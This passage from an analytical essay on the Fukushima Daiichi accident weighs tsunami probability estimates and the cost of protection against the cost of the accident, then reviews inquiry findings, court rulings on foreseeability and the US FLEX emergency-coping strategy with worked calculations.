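Epstein preferred to count tsunamis rather than use hypotheses about the trench. He first assumed that the frequency of an 8 m tsunami on the Sendai plain was between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 a year, then updated this range using Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising probabilities based on evidence. Three tsunamis in 2,800 years gave a mean of about 1 in 700 a year, with a 90% range from 1 in 2,045 to 1 in 361.

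Counting doesn't get rid of judgement either. When Epstein used only the last 400 years, which had no such tsunami, the mean rose to 1 in 431. With so little evidence, the range assumed at the start largely determined the answer. A third version, which combined the rates of earthquakes and tsunamis, gave about 1 in 25,500. This implies that only one large earthquake in 200 raises an 8 m tsunami, but his record has only five earthquakes, too few to establish that. Epstein called these calculations rough first cuts. They also concern the Sendai plain, and he put the Jogan tsunami at only about 4 m at the plant site.

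### From a flooded basement to a melted core

Analysts calculate an accident frequency by multiplying the flood frequency by the chance that the flood destroys the reactor's cooling. In 2007 the Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization, NISA's technical support body, estimated this chance for a flood like the one at Blayais. It assumed that water filled the basement and that grid power returned within 8 to 24 hours.

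According to the Science Council, the chance of core damage was 0.15% for the reactor type used at Fukushima Daiichi's unit 1, 3.5% for the type at units 2 to 5, and 2.4% for the type at unit 6. For the pressurised water reactor in the study, it was below 0.01%. The organisation had examined 16 incidents in this way, and for the 15 other than Blayais the chance was less than 1 in 100 million. It concluded that only Blayais was important to safety and that watertight doors were an effective remedy.

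The study correctly identified flooding as these plants' weakness four years before the disaster. Its percentages were much too low for what happened in 2011, when the grid did not return within a day and all three running reactors melted. Epstein adds that risk studies normally considered one reactor at a time, although a single flood can disable several.

### What protection and the accident cost

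According to the Japanese government's Investigation Committee, TEPCO's staff told managers in 2008 that a barrier against the calculated tsunami would cost tens of billions of yen and take about four years to build. For comparison, Chubu Electric announced in 2011 that it would spend about 100 billion yen on an 18 m seawall and other flood protection at Hamaoka.

Installing watertight doors, raising generators and adding spare batteries are smaller jobs, though their cost depends heavily on the building. Moving a generator to high ground also means moving or duplicating its switchboard, cables and fuel supply.

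The measures also protect against different things. A wall keeps water off the whole site, including the seawater pumps, but only if it stays standing and the water doesn't rise above it. Epstein contrasts the 2.4 km wall at Miyako, which the 2011 tsunami destroyed, with the 15.5 m wall at Fudai, which gave good protection. Watertight doors leave the pumps exposed, but they also keep out water from a typhoon or a burst pipe. Batteries don't stop water, but they keep instruments and valves working for some hours. JSCE now treats walls as protection within the design basis, and watertight openings and alternative power as a further layer for when water gets past the walls.

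The cost of the accident is still rising. In November 2026 Japan's Board of Audit reported that TEPCO expected to pay 13.76 trillion yen in compensation, including the cost of cleaning up contaminated land, up from 12.32 trillion in 2021. The board put the cost of decommissioning at 5.83 trillion or more, according to 日本時事新聞's *東電の賠償に充てた国の資金、回収は最短2050年度 株価が今のままなら15年延びる 検査院* (2026). The two total about 19.6 trillion yen. The government's planning total, which allows more for decommissioning, has been about 23 trillion since late 2023.

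### A break-even calculation

Let *C* be the price of a protective measure, *L* the cost of an accident and *T* the number of years the plant will run. The measure pays for itself if the yearly accident risk it removes is greater than

*p* = *C* / (*L* × *T*)

If a protective measure costs 10 billion yen, an accident would cost 23 trillion yen and the plant operates for 20 years, the break-even annual probability of an accident, *p*, is 10/(23,000 × 20), or 1 in 46,000. Using the audited total of 19.6 trillion yen for the accident, *p* is about 1 in 39,000.

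The same equation gives the most an operator should pay for a measure that removes a known risk. The table assumes that every tsunami earthquake off Fukushima would cause the full accident and that the measure would prevent it entirely.

| Weight on the long-term evaluation | Yearly risk | Most worth spending over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 1,060 | 430 billion yen |
| 5% | 1 in 10,600 | 43 billion yen |
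| 1% | 1 in 53,000 | 9 billion yen |

Building a wall for tens of billions of yen would have been a difficult decision for someone who gave the forecast a 5% weight, but clearly worthwhile at 50%. Doors and raised generators would have been worth buying even for a firm sceptic, if they worked and cost less than a wall.

The calculation simplifies a good deal, and most of the corrections make protection look less worthwhile:

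- A measure that prevents only half of the accidents is worth half as much.
- Discounting future losses at 3% a year moves the threshold from 1 in 46,000 to about 1 in 34,000.
- If a flood led to core damage only 3.5% of the time, as in the 2007 study, the flood itself would have to be more frequent than about 1 in 1,600 a year.
- Nobody in 2008 knew that an accident would cost 23 trillion yen. A planner who expected a tenth of that would have needed a risk above 1 in 4,600.

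However, the 23 trillion yen figure excludes deaths during the evacuation, the loss of people's home towns and the cost of closing other reactors. It also treats a single loss that could bankrupt a company as equivalent to many small losses.

The 1 in 1,060 probability that follows from a 50% weight is well above the threshold even with the tenfold lower accident cost. It is only slightly above the threshold with the 3.5% chance of core damage. With both corrections it is below the threshold, so the case for spending 10 billion yen depended on how seriously a planner took the loss of power.

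TEPCO also had less to lose than Japan as a whole. The state advanced the money for compensation and is recovering it from several sources. If the recovery meets its targets, TEPCO will pay about 5.1 trillion yen in levies, on top of 5.8 trillion for decommissioning. A company that counted only these costs would buy the 10 billion yen measure at risks above about 1 in 22,000, whereas the country would want it at risks as low as 1 in 46,000. Because of this gap, an operator can act rationally and still buy too little protection, which is one argument for having a regulator decide.

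### The price of too much caution

Caution can be expensive too, as it was in Japan after 2011. By 2013 all the country's reactors had shut down, and utilities burned imported gas, oil and coal instead. The economy ministry put the extra fuel cost at about 3.6 trillion yen for the 2013 financial year. High fuel prices and a weak yen inflated that figure, but at that rate a little over six years of shutdown would cost as much as the accident.

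*Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) estimated how many people died because of higher electricity prices. Regional utilities had relied on nuclear power to different degrees, so prices rose by different amounts, in some regions by as much as 38%. The economists first estimated how much people cut their electricity use in response. They then compared deaths in Japan's 21 largest cities to see whether very cold weather killed more people where electricity had become more expensive.

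They found that it did, and attributed at least 1,280 deaths between 2011 and 2014 to the higher prices. The 21 cities hold 28% of the population, so scaling up in proportion gives about 4,500 deaths nationwide. They cited 1,232 deaths from the evacuation and a projection of 130 from radiation, and concluded that the decision to stop nuclear production had probably caused more deaths than the accident.

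Comparing regions is a sensible design, because a national trend such as an ageing population would affect all of them. Its main weakness is that while prices were changing, the government was also urging people to save electricity, with stricter targets in some regions than in others. In *Energy Saving May Kill*, Guojun He and Takanao Tanaka linked these campaigns to extra deaths, mostly on very hot days. Their finding supports the general claim that using less electricity can kill, but makes it harder to say how many deaths were due to price alone. Many Japanese homes also heat with kerosene or gas, and the national figure assumes that small towns responded like big cities.

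The total also omits effects on both sides. It leaves out deaths from air pollution caused by burning more fossil fuel, which would strengthen the case against the shutdown. It also leaves out accidents that the shutdown might have prevented, and nobody had yet rechecked the flood and earthquake defences at some of the closed plants.

The study is a good argument against closing reactors lightly, even as a precaution while experts settle a disputed forecast. It is a much weaker argument against protecting them. Fukushima Daiichi had a capacity of about 4.7 gigawatts and would have produced about 29 billion kilowatt-hours a year if it ran 70% of the time. Spreading 10 billion yen over 20 years of that output would have added about 0.02 yen per kilowatt-hour to a household price of more than 20 yen. Even a 100 billion yen wall would have added less than 1% to the price.

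## Judging whether the failure was foreseeable and avoidable

A planner in 2008 had to decide on protection without knowing whether a large tsunami would come. The inquiries and courts that later judged the planners knew that one had. They asked whether TEPCO and the regulator could have avoided the accident, and the answer depends on three things:

- whether anyone could have foreseen a tsunami above 10 m, the ground level at units 1 to 4
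- whether builders could have finished reasonable protection by March 2011
- whether that protection would have kept the fuel from melting

Whether the failure was foreseeable and whether it was avoidable can have different answers. A dangerous tsunami may have been foreseeable even if a wall designed for it would have failed against the larger one that struck.

### What the inquiries concluded

An independent commission set up by Japan's parliament, the Diet, and chaired by the physician Kiyoshi Kurokawa concluded in July 2012 that the accident was man-made and "could and should have been foreseen and prevented". The commission could demand documents, and it based much of its case on the dealings between TEPCO and the regulators. Both had known since a 2006 study that a flood could cut the plant's power, and both had let safety checks fall behind schedule. This knowledge shows that they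 understood what a large tsunami would do. It is weaker evidence that they should have expected one, because the study assumed a flood level without estimating its likelihood.

The government's Investigation Committee, chaired by the engineer Yotaro Hatamura, looked for causes and declined to assign blame. It concluded that TEPCO and the government had believed a severe accident could not happen in Japan, so they had not prepared for one caused by a natural hazard. In its interim report, the committee also criticised the operators for delays in cooling units 1 and 3. Acton and Hibbs consider this criticism unfair. Fuel damage at unit 1 began two or three hours after the tsunami, and the operators needed almost three hours to get some instruments working again. If Acton and Hibbs are right, the best chances to prevent the accident came years earlier.

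The IAEA concluded in 2015 that nobody had systematically reassessed the plant's exposure to external hazards during its lifetime. Its strongest evidence that the failure was foreseeable was TEPCO's 2008 trial calculation, which gave water levels similar to those of 2011. It also noted that TEPCO had taken no interim measures while the Japan Society of Civil Engineers (JSCE) studied the question.

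Acton and Hibbs write that a plant upgraded to the best standards of the time would have withstood the tsunami. They are less sure that the tsunami could have been predicted. They say only that TEPCO and NISA "might" have predicted one of that size by following international practice, because warning signs are much easier to spot after a disaster. They also describe a missed opportunity in February 2011, the month before the accident, when NISA allowed unit 1 to run for ten more years after a review that concentrated on ageing equipment and did not re-examine the tsunami risk.

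In its 2012 accident report, TEPCO maintained that it could not have foreseen a tsunami that large, since no great earthquake was on record off Fukushima and neither JSCE nor the government's disaster council had assumed one. But in a March 2013 reform plan, it accepted that its preparations had been inadequate and that it should not dismiss the accident as an unavoidable natural disaster. By then TEPCO needed public trust to restart its other reactors, so the admission is not neutral evidence. Its former executives continued to deny in court that they could have foreseen the tsunami.

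### Four plants struck by the same tsunami

The tsunami also hit three other nuclear plants on the same coast, and none of their reactors melted down. The tsunami heights observed in 2011 and the ground levels below come from the National Research Council. The figures for Tokai Daini are above mean sea level, and the others are above O.P.

| | Onagawa | Fukushima Daiichi | Fukushima Daini | Tokai Daini |
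|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest height planned for before 2011 | 13.6 m | 6.1 m | 5.2 m | 5.7 m |
| Tsunami height in 2011 | 13 m | 13 m | 9 m | 5.4 m |
| Main ground level | 14.8 m | 10 m and 13 m | 12 m | 8 m |
| Grid lines left after the earthquake | 1 of 5 | None | 1 of 4 | None |
| Emergency generators after the tsunami | 3 of 5 running | 1 of 12 running | Most disabled | 2 of 3 usable |

Onagawa is the most informative comparison because its tsunami was as high as Fukushima Daiichi's and the plant was closer to the earthquake. The water stayed below the main site. The seawater pumps stood in pits about 100 m from the harbour, with their motors raised. All three reactors reached cold shutdown by early the next morning.

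Foresight mostly explains why Onagawa was better protected than Fukushima Daiichi, though that foresight did not come from a better calculation. When Tohoku Electric planned Onagawa's first reactor, it used historical records to estimate a tsunami height of only about 3 m, much like TEPCO's estimate. The company still built at 14.8 m, and accounts of the decision usually credit Yanosuke Hirai, a former vice-president who took the Jogan tsunami seriously. The choice was also easier than at Fukushima because people on the Sanriku coast knew about the tsunamis of 1896 and 1933.

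Onagawa also had some luck. The coast nearby sank by about a metre during the earthquake, and the water peaked less than a metre below the main site. Seawater still got into the basement of unit 2, flooding cooling pumps and disabling two generators. One grid line happened to survive, so the plant never depended on its generators alone.

Foresight is easier to identify at Tokai Daini because the company had acted on a specific new estimate. The plant lost its grid connection for two days and needed its generators. The new wall around the seawater pumps was 6.1 m high, and the water reached 5.4 m. The pump for one generator flooded through openings that workers had not yet sealed, but the pumps for two more kept working. Acton and Hibbs judge that without these improvements the plant would almost certainly have lost all three. The plant was also lucky in the timing and size of the wave, since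 a tsunami 70 cm higher would have reached the top of the wall.

Luck played a much larger part at Fukushima Daini. TEPCO had estimated the tsunami height there with the same method as at Fukushima Daiichi, and the tsunami exceeded the estimate by almost 4 m. The water stood 2 to 3 m deep beside unit 1. But the site was 2 m higher than the ground at units 1 to 4 of Fukushima Daiichi, and the wave was 4 m lower. One generator and some cooling pumps at unit 3 survived, along with a grid line. After 2002, TEPCO had taken the precaution of making parts of the buildings watertight, but the National Research Council thinks the outcome could have been far worse without the grid line.

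### Plants in other countries

Four plants are too few to show whether Fukushima Daiichi was unusually exposed. Phillip Lipscy, Kenji Kushida and Trevor Incerti therefore collected data on 89 coastal nuclear plants around the world for *The Fukushima Disaster and Japan's Nuclear Plant Vulnerability in Comparative Perspective* (2013). They identified three features that had mattered early in the crisis at the Japanese plants struck in 2011: the height of the site, the height of the seawall, and the position and protection of the backup generators. They compared these features with the highest water levels in the historical record near each plant.

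Japanese plants were relatively poorly protected by international standards, although protection varied widely both inside and outside Japan. Older plants and those owned by the largest utilities tended to be the most exposed. This fits the view that regulators put too little pressure on powerful companies, but it does not prove it, since engineers also knew less about tsunamis when the older plants were built. The study also relies on an incomplete historical record. A plant can look safe, as Fukushima Daiichi once did, because nobody has recorded the largest flood on its coast.

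Some foreign operators had protected their plants in ways that would have helped at Fukushima. Acton and Hibbs describe Taiwan's Chinshan plant, built in the 1970s to essentially the same design as Fukushima Daiichi's units 2 and 3. Its designers assumed a tsunami of 10.73 m and built at 12 m. They also put two gas-turbine generators at 22 m and two water reservoirs at 62 m, so the plant would still have power and water if the flood estimate was too low. In Belgium, a safety review in the 1980s led the operator of the two oldest Doel reactors to put extra generators and cooling equipment in a separate protected building.

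Practice abroad was weaker on backup cooling for plants that lost their seawater or river water. German rules did not require a second source of cooling, and the only French power reactor that had one was still under construction. TEPCO lagged behind good practice in protecting its electricity supply, but many operators elsewhere also lacked a backup for cooling water.

### How the courts divided

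After the accident, evacuees sued the state and TEPCO for damages, shareholders sued TEPCO's former executives, and a criminal court tried three of those executives for negligence.

| Decision | Was a dangerous tsunami foreseeable? | Would action have prevented the accident? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sendai High Court, September 2020 | Yes, by the end of 2002 | Presumed so | State liable |
| Supreme Court, June 2022 | Not decided | Not shown | State not liable |
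| Tokyo District Court, July 2022 | Yes | Yes | Four executives liable |
| Supreme Court, March 2025 | No | Not decided | Two executives acquitted |
| Tokyo High Court, June 2025 | No | Not decided | Executives not liable |

The largest award came in July 2022, when the Tokyo District Court ordered four former executives to pay TEPCO 13.32 trillion yen in a suit brought by 48 shareholders (Fortune, 2022). About 1.6 trillion was for decommissioning, 4.6 trillion for decontamination and related work, and the rest for compensation to victims. The court found that the government's long-term evaluation had "a considerable scientific reliability" because leading researchers had compiled it, according to The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022). It held that a nuclear operator must prevent an accident even if the chance of one is remote. It accepted Muto's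 wish to consult JSCE, but not his failure to protect the plant in the meantime. It also found that making the main buildings and equipment rooms watertight would probably have prevented the disaster.

The Tokyo High Court reversed this decision in June 2025. According to Nuclear Engineering International, Judge Toshikazu Kino agreed that TEPCO should have respected the long-term evaluation, but ruled that it was not enough to justify rushing into construction. On this view, the executives could not have foreseen the tsunami in the sense the law required. The two courts had largely the same evidence but disagreed about how strong it had to be before a director must act on it.

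The criminal case concerned the deaths of dozens of elderly people during the evacuation. Prosecutors had twice declined to bring charges, so court-appointed lawyers prosecuted the case after a citizens' panel forced an indictment. The lawyers argued that the executives knew a tsunami above 10 m could cut the power and cause a major accident. The executives replied that they did not run daily operations and had relied on the company's safety managers. Ichiro Takekuro, a former vice-president, told the court that it was hard to act on vague and unsettled questions, according to DW's *Japan clears executives in Fukushima disaster case*.

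The Tokyo District Court acquitted the three former TEPCO executives in 2019. It considered whether they should have shut the plant down, because other protection might not have been ready in time, and decided that the evidence had not been strong enough to oblige them to do so. The Supreme Court upheld the acquittals of Takekuro and Muto on 5 March 2025 (The Japan Times, 2025). The case against Tsunehisa Katsumata, TEPCO's former chairman, had ended when he died in October 2024.

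Evacuees have had more success suing TEPCO than suing the state, because Japanese law makes a nuclear operator pay for damage whether or not it was at fault. In March 2022 the Supreme Court upheld awards of 1.4 billion yen to about 3,700 people, according to Insurance Journal (2022). Because liability did not depend on fault, the awards are little evidence of whether TEPCO was negligent. To win against the state, evacuees must show that officials acted unlawfully, and the Supreme Court rejected that claim in June 2022.

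Lower courts have followed that decision in 2026. In August, 176 evacuees settled with TEPCO at the Sapporo High Court and withdrew their claims against the government, according to The Japan Times' *Evacuees from Fukushima nuclear meltdown reach settlement with Tepco* (2026). TEPCO apologised and paid an undisclosed sum. In September, the Osaka District Court ordered TEPCO to pay about 90 million yen to some of 221 evacuees, who had sought 2.9 billion. It rejected their claim against the state because it found that regulation could hardly have prevented the accident. The evacuees said they would appeal. In October, the Tokyo District Court also cleared the state and awarded 212 people a little over 63 million yen from TEPCO, or about 300,000 yen each, according to Caixin's *福岛核事故15年后东电公司再遭判赔 废炉作业仍棘手* (2026).

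### A wall built for the calculated tsunami

The 2022 ruling on the state's liability gives the most detailed official argument that action would have failed. The evacuees argued that the industry minister should have ordered TEPCO to protect the plant. In the Supreme Court of Japan's *2021(Ju)342* (2022), the majority tried to work out what would have happened if the minister had given that order.

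Japanese practice was to keep the whole site dry, so the majority reasoned that TEPCO would have built a seawall designed for the tsunami it calculated in 2008, which the judges accepted as a reasonable estimate with a margin for safety. In that calculation, the tsunami rose above the 10 m ground level only at the south-eastern edge of the site for units 1 to 4, and stayed below it along the eastern side, which faces the sea. The wall would therefore have protected mainly the south-east.

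The real tsunami also came over the eastern side and flooded the ground around the main buildings to a depth of up to 5.5 m, compared with about 2.6 m in the calculation. The majority concluded that a wall with an ordinary margin would probably have let in a large amount of water, and that a similar accident could well have followed. The evacuees had not shown that the order would have prevented their losses, so the state did not have to pay.

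A short wall at the south-eastern corner would indeed not have stopped water from the east, but the assumption that TEPCO would have built only that wall is weaker. Justice Mamoru Miura, who dissented, pointed out that the same calculation put the water at around 10 m near the intakes. Earthquakes vary too much to treat such figures as exact, so a careful designer would have protected the eastern side as well.

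A rough calculation supports him. In 2008, TEPCO estimated tsunami heights of 8.4 to 9.3 m at the intakes of units 1 to 4. If real heights scatter around those values by a factor of 1.45, as in the hazard curve described earlier, between 32% and 42% of such tsunamis would exceed 10 m there. Those percentages are somewhat too high, because TEPCO had already assumed the worst position for the fault. Even so, leaving the eastern side open would have left a substantial chance of flooding from the earthquake the wall was designed for.

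A longer wall might still have failed, because the 2011 tsunami would have gone over one that stood only a metre or two above the 10 m ground. Miura argued that such a wall would at least have reduced the water reaching the buildings and made other protection more effective.

### Watertight buildings

Miura's main reply to the majority was that TEPCO should not have relied on a wall alone. A wall would take years to build, leaving the emergency power supply exposed in the meantime. He argued that the law required TEPCO to act sooner by sealing the doors, hatches and pipe openings of the buildings that housed the emergency power supply. The seals would still have been useful once the wall was complete, because one flood could disable all the backup power at once.

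The pattern of damage also suggests that sealing the main buildings could have worked. The tsunami did no significant damage to their outer walls and columns. Water came in through doors and other openings that had almost no protection, including a large equipment entrance facing the sea.

But engineers would have designed the doors for the calculated flood. On a door 2.5 m high, still water 5.5 m deep exerts about three times as much force as still water 2.6 m deep. A door with an ordinary safety margin might have given way, especially under fast-moving water and debris. Designing for the force of a moving wave would have made the doors stronger, but that might not have been enough.

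Even if some seals had failed, others could have helped. The air-cooled generators for units 2 and 4 failed to deliver power only because their switchboards flooded. Keeping the basement that held those switchboards dry could have preserved a source of alternating current near the damaged reactors. The flood would still have disabled the seawater pumps, as it did at units 5 and 6, but the operators would have had instruments and more time to restore cooling.

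Justice Hiroyuki Kanno, who joined the majority, thought that this argument relied on knowledge gained from the accident. He compared it to blaming a hospital for lacking equipment that no medical standard then required, and wrote that no expert seems to have seriously proposed such protection in addition to a seawall. However, French operators had sealed buildings after the Blayais flood of 1999, and in 2007 NISA's own technical support organisation had named watertight doors as an effective remedy for flooding. Kanno's claim that Japanese regulators had not made such doors a standard defence against tsunamis is better supported.

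Justice Koichi Kusano instead asked whether the smaller earthquake in the long-term evaluation would have caused the accident if TEPCO had done nothing, and decided that it probably would not. The shaking would have been much weaker, so the grid connection would probably have survived, and less water would have reached the switchboards of units 1 and 2.

Kusano's argument also depended on several coincidences on 11 March 2011. Unit 3 was drawing its grid power through unit 2 because of construction work, and unit 4 had no fuel in its reactor. He wrote that this dependence on chance horrified him and could be a strong reason to find that the state had breached its duty. If he was right about the grid, the earlier estimates of what protection was worth are too high, because they assumed that every such earthquake would cause the full accident.

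### Whether there was enough time

TEPCO's staff estimated in 2008 that a barrier would take about four years to build. If construction had begun that summer, the barrier would have been unfinished when the tsunami came. If work had started at the end of 2006, the latest date by which the Sendai High Court thought the state should have acted, the barrier would have been ready only about ten weeks before the disaster. Miura thought the minister could have recognised the danger by July 2003, about a year after the government published the long-term evaluation. That would have left more than seven and a half years before the tsunami.

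Sealing buildings should take less time, but even small projects can take a long time, as the unfinished work at Tokai Daini shows. Utilities worked faster once they regarded the danger as real. Within weeks of the accident, Chubu Electric began preparing the ground for its 18 m seawall at Hamaoka and planned to finish the wall by the end of 2012. TEPCO could probably have sealed the most important rooms between 2008 and 2011 if it had treated the work as urgent.

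### Allowing for hindsight

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that knowing how an event turned out tends to make people think it was more predictable. Anyone judging TEPCO is at risk of this hindsight bias. The 15.7 m calculation now stands out from the other studies, committee minutes and disputed forecasts that TEPCO's managers had to consider.

TEPCO's calculation also looks more accurate than it was. Its highest figure nearly matched the water level in 2011, but that figure applied to only one end of the site and was based on an earthquake that would have released less than a twentieth as much energy as the 2011 earthquake. Although TEPCO had not predicted the 2011 tsunami, its finding that a much smaller earthquake could flood the plant was reason enough to act.

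Using only what people wrote and did before the accident is one way to limit hindsight bias. Okamura objected to the omission of the Jogan tsunami in 2009, and the owner of Tokai Daini raised the plant's defences before the 2011 tsunami. These cases show that informed people could reach a more cautious judgement at the time, but not that everyone should have. Several official bodies had looked at the long-term evaluation and left it out of their plans.

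Knowledge of the outcome can also make a failure to act look more excusable. The state won in 2022 because the actual tsunami was too large for the wall that the judges assumed would have been built. If the tsunami had been the calculated size, the state could not have used that defence, even though officials would have made the same decisions. The quality of a decision depends on the whole range of tsunamis that seemed possible when it was made, and a wall or sealed doors could have stopped many of those.

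### Why no liability does not mean a sound estimate

In its 2022 decision, the Supreme Court majority called the 2008 tsunami calculation reasonable and did not endorse TEPCO's older, lower estimate. It did not decide whether officials should have foreseen a dangerous tsunami. It argued that a wall designed for the 2008 estimate would not have helped, because even that estimate was too low. Under that reasoning, the more an estimate understates the hazard, the easier it is for the state to show that following it would not have helped.

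Courts also judge people by the standards of their time. If a whole industry uses the same method and the regulator accepts it, a court may find no individual negligent even though the method leaves out a major source of tsunamis. In a criminal trial, the prosecution must prove its case beyond reasonable doubt. This protects defendants from punishment on weak evidence, but it would be a dangerous rule for choosing a design height, because a plant would need no protection until someone had proved that the tsunami would come.

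A judge could reasonably find that a 50% chance of the long-term evaluation being right was too uncertain a basis for holding an executive criminally responsible for keeping the reactors running. But with that 50% chance, the estimated flood frequency, based on the earlier rough numbers, was more than nine times the IAEA's guidance figure.

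## Preparing for an event beyond the bound: FLEX and its alternatives

The estimates described so far concern how large a hazard can be. After 2011, regulators in several countries also asked operators how their staff would keep the fuel from melting if a plant lost its electricity and cooling water, whatever the cause. An operator can answer this without settling how large a tsunami could occur off Fukushima, because a reactor needs much the same things after a tsunami, an ice storm or a dam failure: water, somewhere for the heat to go, and enough electricity for instruments and valves.

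The US nuclear industry prepares for events beyond the design basis through FLEX, a strategy of keeping portable pumps, generators and connections ready. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Diverse and Flexible Coping Strategies (FLEX) Implementation Guide* (2012) starts from the premise that some chance of such an event will always remain, however good the estimates become. Because these events have no upper limit, the guide defines the emergency by its effects. Each plant must cope with a station blackout at every reactor on the site while also losing normal access to the river, lake or sea that carries away the reactors' heat.

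### From the 2001 attacks to FLEX

US plants had some of the equipment before the Fukushima accident. In February 2002, after the attacks of September 2001, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered operators to prepare to cool a reactor after a large fire or explosion. The operators bought portable pumps and hoses and wrote instructions for using them, but they planned for damage to only part of one reactor. The NRC briefed Japan's regulator, NISA, on these measures. Japan's parliamentary inquiry later found that NISA had not passed the information on to the utilities.

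In the spring of 2011, NRC inspectors checked the American equipment and found some of it in places where an earthquake or flood could destroy it. That July, a task force of senior NRC staff recommended that operators protect the equipment against design-basis hazards and buy enough for all the reactors on a site. It also recommended a new rule requiring plants to survive a blackout for eight hours on installed equipment alone, and for 72 hours with the help of the other equipment on the site.

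The industry proposed FLEX in December 2011. The NRC's *Order Modifying Licenses With Regard to Requirements for Mitigation Strategies for Beyond-Design-Basis* (EA-12-049), issued on 12 March 2012, made the approach compulsory. Operators had to submit plans by February 2013 and finish the work by the end of 2016 at the latest. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, wrote the detailed guide, NEI 12-06, which the NRC accepted as one way to comply. In 2019 the NRC turned the order into a general rule, 10 CFR 50.155, which requires operators to protect the equipment only against hazards of design-basis size.

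The order was a backfit, a new safety requirement imposed on plants that already had licences. The NRC must usually show that a backfit is worth its cost, but not if it finds the requirement necessary for "adequate protection" of the public. It made that finding here, although it also stated in the order that an accident like Fukushima was unlikely in the United States and that the plants posed no imminent threat. The NRC could therefore act without first agreeing on how often extreme floods occur. TEPCO, by contrast, had put off protecting its plant while it waited for JSCE to settle the source of a possible tsunami.

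### Installed, portable and delivered equipment

FLEX has three phases. In the first, operators use equipment installed in the plant, such as batteries and pumps driven by the reactor's own steam. In the second, they connect portable generators and pumps kept on or near the site. In the third, they bring in more equipment from outside until they can restore permanent power and cooling. Each plant calculates how long its phases last, but the first two together must cover at least 24 hours.

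The equipment for the third phase comes mainly from two national centres that opened in 2014, in Memphis and Phoenix. Each holds several sets of generators, pumps and hoses and can send them to any American plant within 24 hours, by road or by air. The industry placed the centres far apart because the guide requires that no single event be able to cut off the supply.

A site with *N* reactors must have *N* + 1 sets of the main portable equipment, so a site with two reactors needs three pumps and three generators. The extra set covers breakdowns and maintenance. An operator may leave a portable machine out of service for up to 90 days as long as *N* sets remain. If fewer than *N* remain, the operator must start restoring the missing capability within 24 hours and arrange a substitute within 72 hours.

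Portable pumps and generators are useless without somewhere to connect them. At Fukushima Daiichi, the crews of TEPCO's power trucks had to look for switchboards that were still dry. The Nuclear Energy Institute therefore calls for permanent connection points, with a primary and an alternate way to deliver both water and electricity. For each, the operator must have good reason to expect that at least one of the two will survive any given hazard. The fittings must also match the equipment sent from Memphis and Phoenix.

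The guide's training requirements are lighter. Crews must practise all time-critical actions at least once every eight years, but they need not connect to the real plant or run its permanent equipment during a drill. Operators need not upgrade their control-room simulators to cover FLEX. The guide also warns against giving this training "undue weight" compared with other training. That is reasonable for a rare event, but it means many workers will seldom have practised these actions.

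The NRC issued two related orders on the same day. EA-12-051 required reliable instruments for measuring the water level in the pools that hold used fuel. During the accident, American officials had feared that the pool at unit 4 was boiling dry, and nobody could read its level. EA-12-050 required reliable vents on boiling water reactors with containments like those at Fukushima Daiichi, where operators had struggled to open the vents. In 2013 the NRC replaced this order with a stricter one that also requires the vents to work after the fuel has melted. The commissioners did not adopt their staff's recommendation to require filters on the vents.

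### A timeline for one reactor

The first phase ends when the batteries or the water runs out. As a simplified example, suppose a pressurised water reactor with a thermal output of 2,400 megawatts loses all alternating current. Its batteries hold 2,000 ampere-hours and normally supply 500 amperes, so they would last four hours.

Operators can extend battery life by load shedding, or switching off everything except the most important valves and one set of instruments. If they cut the load to 150 amperes after one hour, the remaining 1,500 ampere-hours last another ten hours, so the batteries run out at hour 11. If they wait until the end of the second hour, the batteries run out at about hour 8.7, more than two hours sooner.

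The water deadline depends on how much heat the fuel still produces. A common approximation for a reactor that has run for *T* seconds at a power of *P*₀ gives the power *t* seconds after shutdown as

*P* = 0.066 *P*₀ [*t*^(−0.2) − (*t* + *T*)^(−0.2)]

If the example reactor has run at full power for at least 100 days, as the guide assumes, it produces about 24 megawatts of decay heat one hour after shutdown, 13 after ten hours and 10 after a day. A steam-driven pump sends water from a tank to the steam generators, where it boils and carries the heat into the air. Warming and boiling a tonne of water takes about 2,600 megajoules, so a 350-tonne tank lasts about 16 hours.

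The portable pump works only at low pressure, so the operators must first cool the reactor's own water and metal. This cooling could boil off another 80 tonnes of water and bring the deadline forward to about hour 11.

| Hours after the blackout | What the crew must do | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | Make sure the steam-driven pump is running | The steam generators could boil dry in about an hour |
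| 1 | Declare an extended blackout and shed loads | The batteries run out at hour 4 |
| By 8 | Clear a route, tow the generator and connect it to a battery charger | The batteries run out at hour 11 |
| By 9 | Connect a portable pump to another source of water | The tank runs dry at about hour 11 |
| By 24 | Receive the first equipment from outside | The crew has no further spares |

Aiming for hours 8 and 9 leaves a margin of two or three hours. The guide assumes that only the plant's minimum shift is on duty, so the same few people must do both jobs, possibly at several reactors and in the dark.

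The decision at hour 1 is difficult because operators who still hope to restart an emergency generator have a reason to wait. Shedding loads can switch off the circuits needed to start it. But if they wait and the generator does not start, they have used up battery life they needed while setting up the portable one.

At units 2 and 3 of Fukushima Daiichi, the installed cooling lasted more than a day, so portable equipment could have taken over if crews had been able to connect it. It would almost certainly have come too late for unit 1.

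### How reliable the portable equipment is

Many of the machines are commercial models of the kind used on building sites. In *FLEX Equipment Reliability Data*, Linthicum and Powell report failure rates from the records of 99 plants up to about 2019. Portable diesel generators failed to start 4.35% of the time, and diesel-driven pumps 3.4%. The figures for failure during a 24-hour run are much higher, 0.25 for generators and 0.37 for pumps. These appear to be hourly rates multiplied by 24, in which case the actual chances are 22% and 31%.

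If the machines fail independently and nobody repairs them, the chances of getting through 24 hours are as follows.

| | One set | One set and a spare |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | 75% | 94% |
| Pump | 67% | 89% |
| Both | 50% | 83% |

The spare makes a large difference at a site with one reactor. A site with two reactors needs two of its three generators and two of its three pumps to work, and the chance of that falls to 62%. A single spare therefore protects a larger site less well, although the crew at any site could improve the odds by repairing machines or holding the spare back until the first machine failed.

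The estimates for long runs are weak because plants rarely run this equipment for more than an hour. A few breakdowns over very few hours produce a high hourly rate, and multiplying it by 24 for a 24-hour run assumes that the rate stays constant. Some breakdowns may have been early faults in new machines. Where a plant had no record of running time, the analysts assumed half an hour or an hour for each test.

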